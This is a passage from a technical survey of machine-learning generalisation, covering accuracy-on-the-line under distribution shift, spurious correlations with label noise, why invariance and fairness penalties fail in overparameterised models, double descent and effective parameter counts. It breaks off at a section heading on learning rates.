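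Miller and colleagues proved that such a line appears in a simple setting. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points, and the new source moves the clouds closer together or further apart, changes their width, and shifts them in a random direction. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · probit(old accuracy)

where α is the factor by which the distance between the clouds changes and γ the factor by which their width does. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 95% accuracy drops to about 87.5%, and one with 90% to about 81.5%. The better model stays better. The random shift has little effect because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses.

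For some changes of source, models' accuracies on the old and new data did not fall on a line. When models were trained to detect tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals, those with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on a new one. For CIFAR-10 images with ordinary random noise added, the line explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy. It explained 93% when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images themselves.

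Miller and colleagues discuss the results of D'Amour and colleagues and see "no clear contradiction", since both groups found that some changes of source give predictable results and others do not. The two studies also compare different sets of models. A line fitted to models of widely varying quality can look almost perfect and still leave room for differences between seeds. If accuracy on the new data has a standard deviation of 15 points across all models, and models typically miss the line by 1.5 points, the line explains 99% of the variation. Someone can rely on the line to choose between a weak model and a strong one, but it predicts the same result for two models with the same validation score, even though each typically misses that prediction by 1.5 points.

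### When the line breaks or reverses

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions under which models with higher validation accuracy do worse on new data. Their main experiment also used satellite images. They selected training images so that the region correlated with the label, replaced 50% of the labels with wrong ones, and trained more than 400 networks of various designs and widths.

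| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Exact | Positive |
| Noisy | Exact | Negative |
| Noisy | Not exact | Positive, but weaker |

The spurious correlation was present in all three cases, so it alone was not enough to reverse the line. The reversal also required label noise and a model that fitted it exactly. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the label, the relation was positive at low levels of label noise and negative at high levels. Sanyal and colleagues also report evidence that neither reversal would occur without the spurious correlation.

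Their explanation is that the model stores the wrong labels in irrelevant features, as in benign overfitting. That may do little harm on data from the same source, but a distribution shift can change those features.

Suppose a linear model's core feature adds +1 or −1 to its output, and the sign of the output decides the class. The model has also fitted noise, giving each of 400 irrelevant features a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. In the training data, these features have mean zero and standard deviation 1, so their contributions mostly cancel, leaving a disturbance of about 0.2 that almost never changes the sign. If every irrelevant feature then shifts by 0.5 in a direction unrelated to its weight, the contributions still mostly cancel, and the output changes by about 0.1. If each shift instead goes against the sign of its weight, every output falls by 400 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2, and the model misclassifies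 nearly all positive examples.

The first shift resembles the random shift in Miller and colleagues' theorem. The second meets the conditions of a theorem by Sanyal and colleagues: the weights on the irrelevant features must be at least a certain size, the shift must oppose those weights, and the outputs must be close enough to zero for the shift to flip their sign. The shift need not oppose the weights exactly. In a simulation with one core feature, 299 irrelevant ones and 20% label noise, the relation between accuracy on the original and shifted data was negative when the shift was within 45 degrees of the most damaging direction. Without label noise, the relation was positive at every angle. More training data raised accuracy on the original source in both cases, but with label noise it lowered accuracy on the shifted data.

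Fitting noise and relying on spurious features are separate problems on held-out data, but here they interact. Fitting noise can make a model more sensitive to changes in features it should have ignored, while hardly affecting its validation score.

#### What separates the two cases

The line can also break without label noise. The two rules in the example both score 97.4% on validation data, so no formula based on that score could predict 97.4% for one and 50% for the other. A line is likely when models differ mainly in how well they use the same features and the new source makes those features harder for all of them to use. It breaks when models use different features and the new source changes how useful only some of those features are.

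Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular robustness tests do not include shifts in spurious correlations that would harm a model. Salaudeen and colleagues showed in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that the strong positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy disappears in benchmarks where the spurious correlation reverses.

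A line can also hide failures within one test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for groups of examples on which the relation breaks down. According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and looked for examples that the most accurate ones tended to get wrong. They excluded examples that were just hard to classify. A search like this will find some exceptions by chance, so it matters more that the examples in a group had recognisable content in common.

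Checking for a line requires labelled examples from the new source. Miller and colleagues suggest that finding a line for one change of source makes a line for similar changes more likely, but validation data alone cannot establish either line.

### Court judgments and cancer survival

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues studied models that predict the outcome of claims in the UK Employment Tribunal. Such a model would be useful before a hearing, but researchers usually have only judgments written afterwards, whose wording can reveal the result, as when "Claimant failed to" suggests a loss. Held-out judgments contain the same clues, so a model that relies on these clues can still score well on them.

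The researchers trained a linear classifier on 32,030 claims, using short case summaries and 5,000 three-word phrases as features. A language model marked 200 of the phrases as likely to reveal the outcome. The table gives each version's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives equal weight to wins, losses and other outcomes.

| Phrases used | Macro-F1 |
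|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.27 |
| All in training, revealing ones removed from the test | 60.85 |
| Revealing ones removed from training and test | 61.62 |
| Only the 200 revealing phrases | 56.07 |

A model using only the 200 phrases beat legal experts, who scored about 51 with the same summaries. Removing the phrases before training lowered the score by only 0.65 points, so the measured inflation is small. The first and third models therefore have almost the same score, although one uses the revealing phrases and the other cannot. The true inflation could be larger, because the list of phrases was rough. A law professor who checked 30 phrases agreed with the language model on only 53% of them. The summaries also came from texts written after the decision, so other clues probably remain.

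Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, also found that two different models scored equally, in this case when predicting ten-year survival after treatment for prostate cancer. Their first model, an ensemble of decision trees trained on about 68,000 patients, sometimes predicted better survival for a more advanced tumour, all else equal. They surveyed five clinicians and trained a second model that could never predict better survival as any of nine features, such as age or tumour stage, increased. Both models ranked a random survivor above a random non-survivor 77% of the time. When they repeatedly trained the models on smaller samples, the constraints improved the score with 100 or 200 patients and made no difference with more. The gap between the two models' predictions shrank as the samples grew, then levelled off.

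### What remains in small models

A model too small to fit noisy labels exactly would probably avoid the reversal that Sanyal and colleagues found. It would also avoid one source of arbitrary choice, the many different ways an overparameterised model can fit its training data exactly. D'Amour and colleagues analysed random-features models that differed only in their random first layer. The models had the same error on data from the training source, but a small shift in the data, aimed at one model, could triple that model's error while barely affecting the others.

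Structural failures would remain, because a small model trained well enough will also use a spurious feature that makes it more accurate. Ties would also remain wherever two explanations fit the data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model with two unknown parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so data from that period determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.3 per day fits both β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.4 with D = 10. Held-out data from the same weeks could not separate the two, but about 3% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second.

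Real data can produce such ties too. Genetic risk scores are linear models, and many of the variants they use are almost perfectly correlated with their neighbours. Researchers therefore group the variants and keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. The scores did about equally well on held-out British participants in a large health database, but their errors varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between the scores' errors on British and non-British participants was only 0.135, and a standard method for choosing the variants did no better on non-British participants than choosing at random.

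## A proof that exact fitting can prevent a model from ignoring a spurious feature, 2022

When two rules score equally on a validation set from one source, data from a second source can sometimes distinguish them, because a spurious correlation is often stronger in one source than in another. Researchers have therefore trained models with a penalty for behaving differently across sources. The penalties helped small models but had little effect on models large enough to fit every training label. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2023) gave a mathematical reason in *Malign Overfitting*, first released in 2022. They proved that, in one simple setting, any learning rule that fits all the training data with a certain margin relies on the spurious feature.

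### Penalties for behaving differently across sources

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues call each source of data an environment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). In their example, a network has to tell cows from camels. Cows stand in green pastures in 80% of the photographs from one country and in 90% of those from another. This variation is the clue that the correlation is spurious, and pooling and shuffling the photographs hides it.

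Their method, IRM, looks for features on which the same classifier is the best possible one in every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, adds up the following quantity over the environments and minimises the total:

average loss + λ · (slope)²

The slope is the rate at which an environment's average loss changes when all the model's outputs are scaled up slightly. If the slope is zero in every environment, the model's confidence is right for each of them.

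Suppose that camels stand in deserts as often as cows stand in pastures, and that a rule based on the background is right 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another. With the logistic loss, the best output for this rule is the logarithm of the odds of being right, which is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in the first country and ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in the second. No single output is best in both countries, so the penalty is positive. A rule based on the animal's shape that is equally reliable in both countries has the same best output in both, so its penalty can be zero.

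Fairness researchers use similar penalties for groups of people. MinDiff, part of a toolkit for the TensorFlow software, penalises differences between two groups in the model's outputs on positive examples. The penalty is meant to shrink the gap in false-negative rates, the share of each group's positive examples that the model misses.

### Why the penalties stop working

In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) tested MinDiff on CelebA, with blond hair as the positive class and men and women as the groups. Networks of width 11 or more could fit every training label. The table gives the gap in false-negative rates on test images, in percentage points.

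| Network width | Fits every training label | Gap without MinDiff | Gap with MinDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| 9 | No | 44.8 | 42.4 |
| 19 | Yes | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| 64 | Yes | 42.5 | 41.6 |

Only the narrowest network benefited much, and its result varied by several points between runs, so these figures alone do not show a sharp change at the threshold. The contrast was clearer on Waterbirds, where MinDiff substantially reduced the gap for small models and had no effect on large ones.

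The training records show why this failure occurs. After about 20,000 steps, a large network trained on CelebA reached zero training loss, and the gap between the two groups on the training data fell to zero at the same time. A model that makes no mistakes on the training data has the same training error rate for both groups, which Veldanda and colleagues call an "illusion of fairness". The penalty is then close to zero, however large the gap is on new images.

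The same thing happens to IRMv1. If a model gives every training example a margin of 10, the slope is about 0.00045 in size and its square about 0.0000002. These values are the same whether the model reached those margins by recognising animals or by using the background and memorising the exceptions. Larger margins shrink the penalty further, so IRMv1 favours classifiers that fit the training data with wide margins, a bias that Wald and colleagues also describe.

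A penalty can fail in this way even when the model has not memorised the whole dataset. *FRAPPE* (2023) reports an experiment with MinDiff on the Adult dataset in which only 0.1% of the original training data had group labels. The gap soon vanished on the training data but kept growing on the test data. *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024) likewise attributes IRM's weaker results in overparameterised networks largely to overfitting.

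One remedy is flooding, which keeps the training loss from reaching zero by reversing the direction of training whenever the loss drops below a chosen level. To compare models fairly, Veldanda and colleagues adjusted each group's decision threshold until the gap between groups was at most 10 points, then measured average error. For the widest CelebA network, the error was 6.07% with MinDiff alone, 4.70% with early stopping added and 4.67% with flooding added. Flooding helped little on Waterbirds, where early stopping and a ridge penalty worked better.

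These experiments cover particular penalties, so they leave open whether a cleverer method could fit every training example and still ignore the spurious feature.

### A model with two environments

In the model that Wald and colleagues analysed, each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is a list of d numbers:

x = y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s + noise

The vector μ_c is the core direction, and μ_s is a spurious direction perpendicular to it. The noise consists of d independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ². The number θ, between −1 and 1, sets the strength and sign of the spurious correlation and differs between environments. The learner receives N₁ examples from an environment with θ = 1 and N₂ from one with a different θ, along with the environment each example came from. The two directions are random and are not given to the learner. It returns a weight vector w, and the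 predicted label is the sign of w·x.

The robust error of w is its highest error rate over all values of θ from −1 to 1, including environments where the spurious correlation is reversed. If w is perpendicular to μ_s, its error rate is the same in every environment, and the classifier is called invariant.

The normalised margin is the smallest value, over all training examples, of

y·(w·x) / (‖w‖ · √(σ²d))

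where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Dividing by √(σ²d), the typical length of the noise in an input, keeps margins comparable as d grows. A positive margin means that w classifies every training example correctly.

Theorem 1 starts from given sample sizes, a target error and a required margin γ. The margin can be as small as one likes, provided it is positive, but it cannot exceed a limit proportional to 1/√N, where N is the total number of examples. The theorem states that there are values of d and σ, and lengths of μ_c and μ_s, for which the following all hold with high probability:

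- An algorithm that does not fit the training data with margin γ has a robust error below the target.
- Fitting the data with margin γ is possible. Multiplying each training input by its label and averaging the results gives a classifier that does so.
- Any classifier that a learning rule produces from the data, and that separates them with margin γ, has a robust error of at least 1/2.

An error of 1/2 is no better than guessing. Sagawa and colleagues had proved a similar failure for the max-margin classifier, but the last part of this theorem applies to every learning rule that reaches the margin, whatever penalty or weighting it uses.

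### How the proof works

With far more dimensions than examples, w is in effect a weighted sum of the training inputs:

w = b₁·y₁·x₁ + b₂·y₂·x₂ + … + b_N·y_N·x_N

Any other part of w would be perpendicular to all the training inputs, so it could not help fit them. It would also be almost perpendicular to μ_c and μ_s, because the learner's only information about these directions comes from the training examples.

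The noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular too, so on training example i, the product y·(w·x) is about bᵢ·σ²d, which comes from that example's own noise. In the theorem's setting, this term is much larger than the contributions of the two signals, so fitting every example requires every weight bᵢ to be positive. The normalised margin is then about the smallest bᵢ divided by S, where S is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A margin of γ therefore requires every weight to be at least γ·S.

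A new example has noise that w has never met, so the signals decide the prediction. Let B₁ and B₂ be the total weights of the examples from the two environments, and suppose that θ is 0 in the second, so that only examples from the first contain μ_s. In an environment with strength θ, the average of y·(w·x) is

‖μ_c‖²·(B₁ + B₂) + θ·‖μ_s‖²·B₁

At θ = −1, this is negative when the spurious term is the larger one, and the classifier then gets more than half of new examples wrong. The margin requirement makes B₁ at least N₁·γ·S, since each of the N₁ examples has a weight of at least γ·S. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, B₁ + B₂ is at most √N·S. The spurious term must therefore win whenever

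‖μ_s‖² / ‖μ_c‖² > √N / (N₁·γ)

The theorem uses a μ_s long enough for this to happen. It also covers slightly negative values of θ in the second environment, but not strongly negative ones, because the weights on that environment's examples could then cancel the spurious direction.

In their simulations, Wald and colleagues used 800 examples from the first environment and 100 from the second, with μ_s twice as long as μ_c. The table shows what the formula gives for these numbers when θ = 0 in the second environment and d is very large. Each score is the average of y·(w·x) relative to its random variation, in arbitrary units. A higher score means fewer errors, and a negative score means an error rate above 1/2.

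| Weight per example (first, second environment) | Normalised margin | Score at θ = 1 | Score at θ = 0 | Score at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.033 | 137 | 30 | −77 |
| 0.01, 1 | 0.001 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| 0, 1 | about 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Equal weights fit the data with the widest margin but fail when the correlation reverses. Giving the first environment no weight removes the spurious direction, but it also removes the margin on that environment's 800 examples. The middle row, a compromise between the two, fits every training example and still works when the correlation reverses. This is consistent with the theorem because μ_s is only twice as long as μ_c here. For a margin of 0.001, the inequality guarantees failure once μ_s is a little over six times as long as μ_c.

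Held-out data from the two training environments would favour the wrong classifier. Equal weights score higher than the invariant classifier in both environments, partly because equal weighting uses all 900 examples to estimate the core direction. The large difference between the scores of 137 and 30 is the warning sign.

### A good classifier that the data cannot reveal

A classifier that fits every training example and ignores the spurious feature exists in this setting. It is the equally weighted sum minus that sum's component along μ_s. This classifier is perpendicular to μ_s, so its error is the same in every environment. The subtraction hardly changes the margins, because most of each training example's margin comes from its own noise.

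But this construction uses the exact direction μ_s, which the learner does not have. The learner can estimate μ_s by subtracting the average of y·x in the second environment from the average in the first, but in high dimensions the estimate is mostly noise from the training examples. Subtracting a multiple of this estimate lowers the weights on the first environment's examples. When θ is 0 in the second environment, the spurious direction disappears only if the weights on the first environment's examples add up to zero, which is impossible if every weight is positive.

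### A two-stage algorithm

The algorithm in the theorem's first part splits each environment's data in half. In the first stage, it multiplies each input in one half by its label and averages the results, which gives one vector per environment, w₁ and w₂. In the second stage, it uses the other half to choose two numbers, v₁ and v₂, for the combined classifier v₁·w₁ + v₂·w₂. It picks the pair that best fits the labels among those that give positive examples the same average output in both environments.

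For any w chosen without looking at the second half, those two averages differ by (θ₁ − θ₂)·(w·μ_s), apart from sampling error. Making them equal therefore makes w perpendicular to μ_s. For example, if θ is 1 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, the solution is v₁ = −0.5 and v₂ = 1. The spurious parts cancel, and half of the core direction remains. If θ were the same in both environments, the constraint would not help identify the spurious direction.

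The split matters because each example's own noise inflates the output on any data used to compute w₁ and w₂. Averages over those data would mostly reflect memorisation, as they did in the penalties that failed. In the second stage, the algorithm adjusts only two numbers, far too few to memorise the examples. If the final error is low enough, the classifier may still get every training example right, but with margins far below γ.

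In the simulations, Wald and colleagues increased d and repeated each run with 15 random seeds. When d was small, methods such as IRMv1 produced more robust classifiers than ordinary training did. This advantage faded once the classifiers fitted all the training data, but the two-stage classifiers stayed robust.

On Waterbirds, models began to fit every training image at about 1,000 features, and a fairness penalty had almost no effect on models larger than that. The two-stage method reduced the gap in false-negative rates by about 20% at every size. This supports the proposed mechanism, but most of the gap remained, so the method is much less effective on images than in the theory.

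#### Held-out predictions without environment labels

The two-stage algorithm needs to know which environment each example came from. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, use held-out predictions instead. They train two networks on random halves of the data, and each predicts the labels of the half it has not seen. They then train a third network on all the data, with a loss that gives more weight to examples whose held-out predictions were wrong and less to those whose predictions were right. A network that relies on the background misclassifies held-out images of birds on mismatched backgrounds, so those images get more weight.

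Without any group labels, this raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA. On a dataset of online comments, worst-group accuracy rose only from 67.2% to 68.1%.

Bayat and colleagues also analysed ordinary training of a linear model with a vanishing ridge penalty. They proved that the model's predictions on new inputs follow the spurious feature if that feature is strong enough and each input contains enough noise of its own to memorise. Without that noise, the same training converges to the core feature, because the model has no other way to fit the minority examples.

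### How far the result reaches

The theorem applies to linear classifiers with fixed inputs. Deep networks learn their own features, and a network whose features already separate the classes cleanly might need to memorise very little. The Waterbirds experiment does not establish whether this happens.

For any margin chosen in advance, the theorem gives a problem on which every rule with that margin fails. It does not show that exact fitting fails on every problem with a spurious feature, and the middle row of the table is a case where it succeeds. The theorem also does not rule out that a learning rule could avoid the failure if its margin shrinks towards zero as the problem gets harder. But common training methods tend to widen the margin, so they are unlikely to avoid the failure this way.

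Invariance penalties also have weaknesses unrelated to exact fitting. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that IRM can fail even with unlimited data and infinitely many environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM can fail badly unless the test data are sufficiently similar to the training data, although it was meant for cases where the two differ. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) tries to reduce overfitting to a small number of environments by extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty beyond them.

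Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, showed that wrong labels can make overparameterised linear models more likely to rely on a spurious feature. Suppose a spurious feature matches the true label in 900 of 1,000 examples and the core feature matches it in all of them. A model using the spurious feature has to memorise 100 examples, and one using the core feature none. If a quarter of the labels in every group are then flipped, these numbers rise to 300 for the spurious feature and 250 for the core feature. The core feature's advantage falls from 100 examples to 50, so a spurious feature that needs smaller weights is more likely to give the solution with the smaller norm.

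In synthetic tests, IRM and group DRO resisted label noise better than ordinary training did. On real benchmarks with added label noise, Qiao and Low found no clear evidence that such methods did better than ordinary training. They suggest that spurious correlations may harm ordinary training less in practice than in theory.

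## Whether model size is the cause, 2021 to 2026

In many of the experiments so far, researchers made models larger and measured how an error rate changed. But adding parameters usually changes other things, such as how strongly a ridge penalty acts or which solution training finds among those that fit the data exactly. Later researchers therefore asked whether size itself explains double descent, and whether larger models really rely more on spurious features.

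### Two ways of adding parameters

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) repeated the 2018 experiments of Belkin and colleagues on decision trees, boosting and random-features regression. In all three, the second descent began exactly where the method of adding parameters changed.

In the simplest case, decision trees, Belkin and colleagues had added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then averaged more and more fully grown trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, test error fell as leaves were added and then either levelled off or rose, as the classical account predicts. With the size of each tree fixed, adding trees reduced the error until it levelled off, and never raised it. The double-descent curve is the first of these curves followed by the second.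 Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it by switching from adding leaves to adding trees earlier.

Boosting trains small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. The original experiment added trees until training error was near zero, then averaged several boosted models. Here too, neither step produced a second descent by itself.

Curth and colleagues proved that, in regression, a minimum-norm fit with more features than examples makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n combined features, where n is the number of examples. These combinations are the directions in which the training inputs vary, and finding them requires no labels. Past the threshold, the model therefore still fits only n numbers to the labels even as the number of features grows, and the extra features only improve the n directions. This agrees with the earlier explanation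 of the peak, because better directions have fewer very small singular values.

The number of directions and the number of features can also vary separately. With 10,000 MNIST images, Curth and colleagues used only some of the directions and added features. Error fell, even though these models could not fit every training label. When they alternated between adding directions and adding features, the error curves had several peaks, some well past 10,000 features. A second descent therefore does not require a model to cross the interpolation threshold.

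### Effective parameters

All these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, s₁(x)·y₁ + … + sₙ(x)·yₙ. A tree, for example, gives equal weight to every label in the leaf that x falls into. Curth and colleagues define the effective number of parameters on a set of m inputs as

(n/m) · sum over the m inputs of [s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)²]

If a model averages the labels of the k nearest examples, each weight is 1/k and the formula gives n/k, which is 20 for 100 examples and five neighbours. For ordinary regression with fewer features than examples, the count on the training inputs equals the number of features.

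Once a regression fits every label, its prediction at each training input is that input's own label, so the effective parameter count on the training inputs stays at n as the model grows. The count on new inputs can be very different. In the earlier example with a single training input of 0.01, the prediction at x = 1 was 100 times the training label, so the model has one parameter but an effective count of 100², or 10,000. After the second input is added, the prediction is about 0.01 or 1.01 times the label, depending on the second input's value, and the count is about 0.0001 or 1.

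In all three experiments, the count on new inputs rose until the second descent began, then fell. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this count, the double-descent curves became U-shaped.

Hastie and colleagues' formula shows how this happens. Independent label noise of variance σ² adds σ² times the sum of squared weights to a prediction's variance. The effective count is therefore n/σ² times the error from noise. The table applies this to 100 examples with the same signal and noise as before.

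| Parameters | Effective parameters on new inputs | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 1 |
| 90 | 900 | 9 |
| 110 | 1,000 | about 10.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 11 | about 4.6 |

Past the threshold, the effective count falls from 1,000 to 11 as parameters are added. Over that range, the error plotted against the count is U-shaped, with its minimum near 125. The models with 50 and 200 parameters have the same effective count but different errors, because the larger one misses half of the signal. The count measures sensitivity to noise in the labels, so it resembles Nikolaou's measure of expressed noise. Computing the count requires no labels for the new inputs. Curth and colleagues give a small example in which it helped choose between boosted models that all had zero training error.

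#### Extension to neural networks

It is not obvious how to write a neural network's predictions as a weighted sum of its training labels. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) treated each training step as a small linear change to the predictions and added up the changes. With the squared loss, the total is a weighted sum of the labels plus a term that depends on the starting weights. The approximation works well when the steps are small, but it takes a lot of computation because it requires a gradient for every training and test example at every step.

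They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As the networks grew, the effective count on training images kept rising, but the count on new images fell once the networks passed the threshold. The two counts also diverged in grokking, where a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data.

An earlier measure gave a similar picture. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, counted the directions in parameter space along which the training loss curves sharply. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the curvatures, their effective dimensionality is

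λ₁/(λ₁ + z) + λ₂/(λ₂ + z) + …

where z is a positive constant. Curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.01 with z = 1 give about 1.9, so in effect the data determine two of the three directions. For versions of ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, this number closely followed test loss once training loss was low, and it fell as the networks became wider. It also distinguished networks with the same number of parameters. Wide, shallow ones had a higher effective dimensionality and a higher test loss than deeper ones, so "size" covers changes with different effects.

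#### A measure that keeps some of the second descents

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that Curth and colleagues' effective parameter count is essentially defined by test error, so plotting test error against it can never show double descent. The count's link to the noise term in test error supports part of this objection, but the count leaves out the error from missed signal.

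Their own measure uses no labels. It compares the feature vectors that a model computes for pairs of inputs:

complexity = 1 − average of cos²(angle between the two feature vectors)

If the vectors are always parallel, changing the prediction for one input changes the predictions for all the others, and complexity is 0. If they are always perpendicular, the model can set each prediction separately, and complexity is 1. For models whose features change during training, Allerbo and Schön use the gradients of the output with respect to the parameters. They average the complexity over training and give more weight to steps that reduced the loss more.

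By this measure, random-features regression and random forests still show double descent, but neural networks and boosted trees do not, because their complexity eventually falls as they get larger. Adding trees to a forest moves the two measures in opposite directions. It increases the range of functions the forest can represent, which raises complexity in Allerbo and Schön's sense, but it also makes each prediction average more labels, which lowers the effective count.

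Allerbo and Schön also question the original network experiment on MNIST, where the second descent began exactly at the network size at which Belkin and colleagues stopped reusing trained weights. This change is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the peak had also appeared without weight reuse. Allerbo and Schön themselves found a peak on CIFAR photographs when they started every network from random weights.

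The dispute is about how to measure complexity. All sides agree that making these models larger past the threshold reduced their test error. Judging by the effective counts, this was probably because the larger models were less sensitive to noise in individual labels. Averaging several models or adding a ridge penalty can have the same effect.

### Whether a preference for simple solutions explains it

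Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that double descent and benign overfitting need no new theory because they require only a flexible model that prefers simple solutions without ruling out others. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias.

One of Wilson's examples is a polynomial with a penalty of γ^j·w_j² on the coefficient of x^j, where γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it is on x and 32,768 if it is on x¹⁵. If the data lie on a straight line, the model fits the line, but it can still use high powers when the data require them. Wilson compared a second-order polynomial, a 15th-order one, and a 15th-order one with this kind of penalty on three regression problems. The penalised version did as well as the others or better at every training set size. A 150th-order version could also fit pure noise.

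Wilson points to a decades-old bound that covers such models. Before seeing the training data, assign each possible model h a probability P(h), with the probabilities adding up to at most 1. For losses between 0 and 1, the following then holds for all of them together with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

A code that describes models in bits provides such probabilities, and models with shorter descriptions get higher ones. With 50,000 examples, a model that takes 1,400 bits to describe has a true error at most about 10 points above its training error, with 95% confidence. A network that has memorised random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images typically takes at least 166,000 bits to describe, because each label carries about 3.3 bits. The bound is then above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. This type of bound can therefore distinguish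 the two cases that Zhang and colleagues compared, which Rademacher complexity cannot. Wilson cites a refined version that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%.

According to Wilson, trained networks with more parameters can often be stored in less memory than smaller ones. The reason is still unknown. One suggestion is that solutions whose parameters can change without much affecting the loss take up a larger share of the parameter space in large networks. The details of gradient descent may matter less than expected. In one experiment Wilson cites, researchers drew parameters at random until they found a network with a low training loss, and it performed competitively with trained networks on new data.

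#### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that explanations like Wilson's are incomplete. A classical theorem shows that if a class of models can match every possible labelling only for sets of points up to some finite size, then with enough data, all its models have training errors close to their true errors. Newer explanations instead rely on the simplicity of a single fitted model, defined as having a small norm, being smooth or having a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking this kind of simplicity to low error on new data.

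How simple a single model is depends on the code used to describe it, since a description that is short in one code can be long in another. Counting parameters has the same problem. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but with the right α they can reproduce any labelling of a set of suitably placed points, however large the set.

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that bounds like the one Wilson uses are valid for individual models. But such a bound is useful only if the models that fit the data have high prior probability, and whether they do depends on the data. Wilson partly agrees, since he cites evidence that both large networks and real-world data tend towards short descriptions. He and Sterkenburg and colleagues disagree about how much this match explains. Wilson treats it as an observed regularity that makes the success of large models unsurprising, while Sterkenburg and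 colleagues want to know why it exists. One possibility they discuss is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them.

Even a complete answer would not show that large models use core features, because the bound applies only to new data from the same source. The rule "waterbirds are the ones on water" may well have a shorter description than any rule that recognises the birds themselves. If so, a preference for short descriptions could lead a model to rely on the background and still reach a low validation loss. In the small-weight example of Puli and colleagues, a preference for small norms favoured the spurious feature in the same way.

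### Larger models and rare groups

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reported more favourable results for larger models than the 2020 experiments had. The researchers varied the width or depth of two types of image network, ResNet and VGG, and of the language model BERT. They used ordinary training, without group labels, and started some networks from random weights and others from pretrained ones. Increasing model size did not hurt worst-group performance in any setup, and sometimes helped. Larger pretrained models consistently did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, where a model judges how two sentences are related.

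This is consistent with the 2020 result, in which larger models had higher worst-group error under reweighted training. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues also found no clear harm from size, because worst-group error was high in both small and large models. The two studies differ mainly on whether size helps, probably because they enlarged different things. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues took their inputs from one fixed pretrained network and enlarged only the classifier on top. Pham and colleagues enlarged the pretrained network itself, which can also provide better features. If a larger network recognises birds more reliably, a model that relies on the bird has fewer images to memorise. In the 2020 simulation, larger size did harm only when the core features were about as noisy as the spurious ones or noisier.

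Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models when group labels are unknown. When the labels are available, training a small model on reweighted data or removing data to balance the groups may work better, as both did in the 2020 experiments.

#### Changes in the inputs alone

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) studies covariate shift, another kind of shift in which the inputs follow a new distribution but the relation between inputs and label stays the same. It proves that, for random-features regression with Gaussian inputs, error, bias and variance on the shifted data never increase as a model gains parameters beyond the number it needs to fit its training data.

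The hospital example in the first section does not meet this condition, because the hospital's marks stop predicting illness at new hospitals. But a change in how often boats appear on blue backgrounds can count as covariate shift, because the boat alone determines the label in both sources. The theorem still does not conflict with the reweighted image experiments, because it covers regression with fixed random features and no group weights.

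#### The same network at different learning rates

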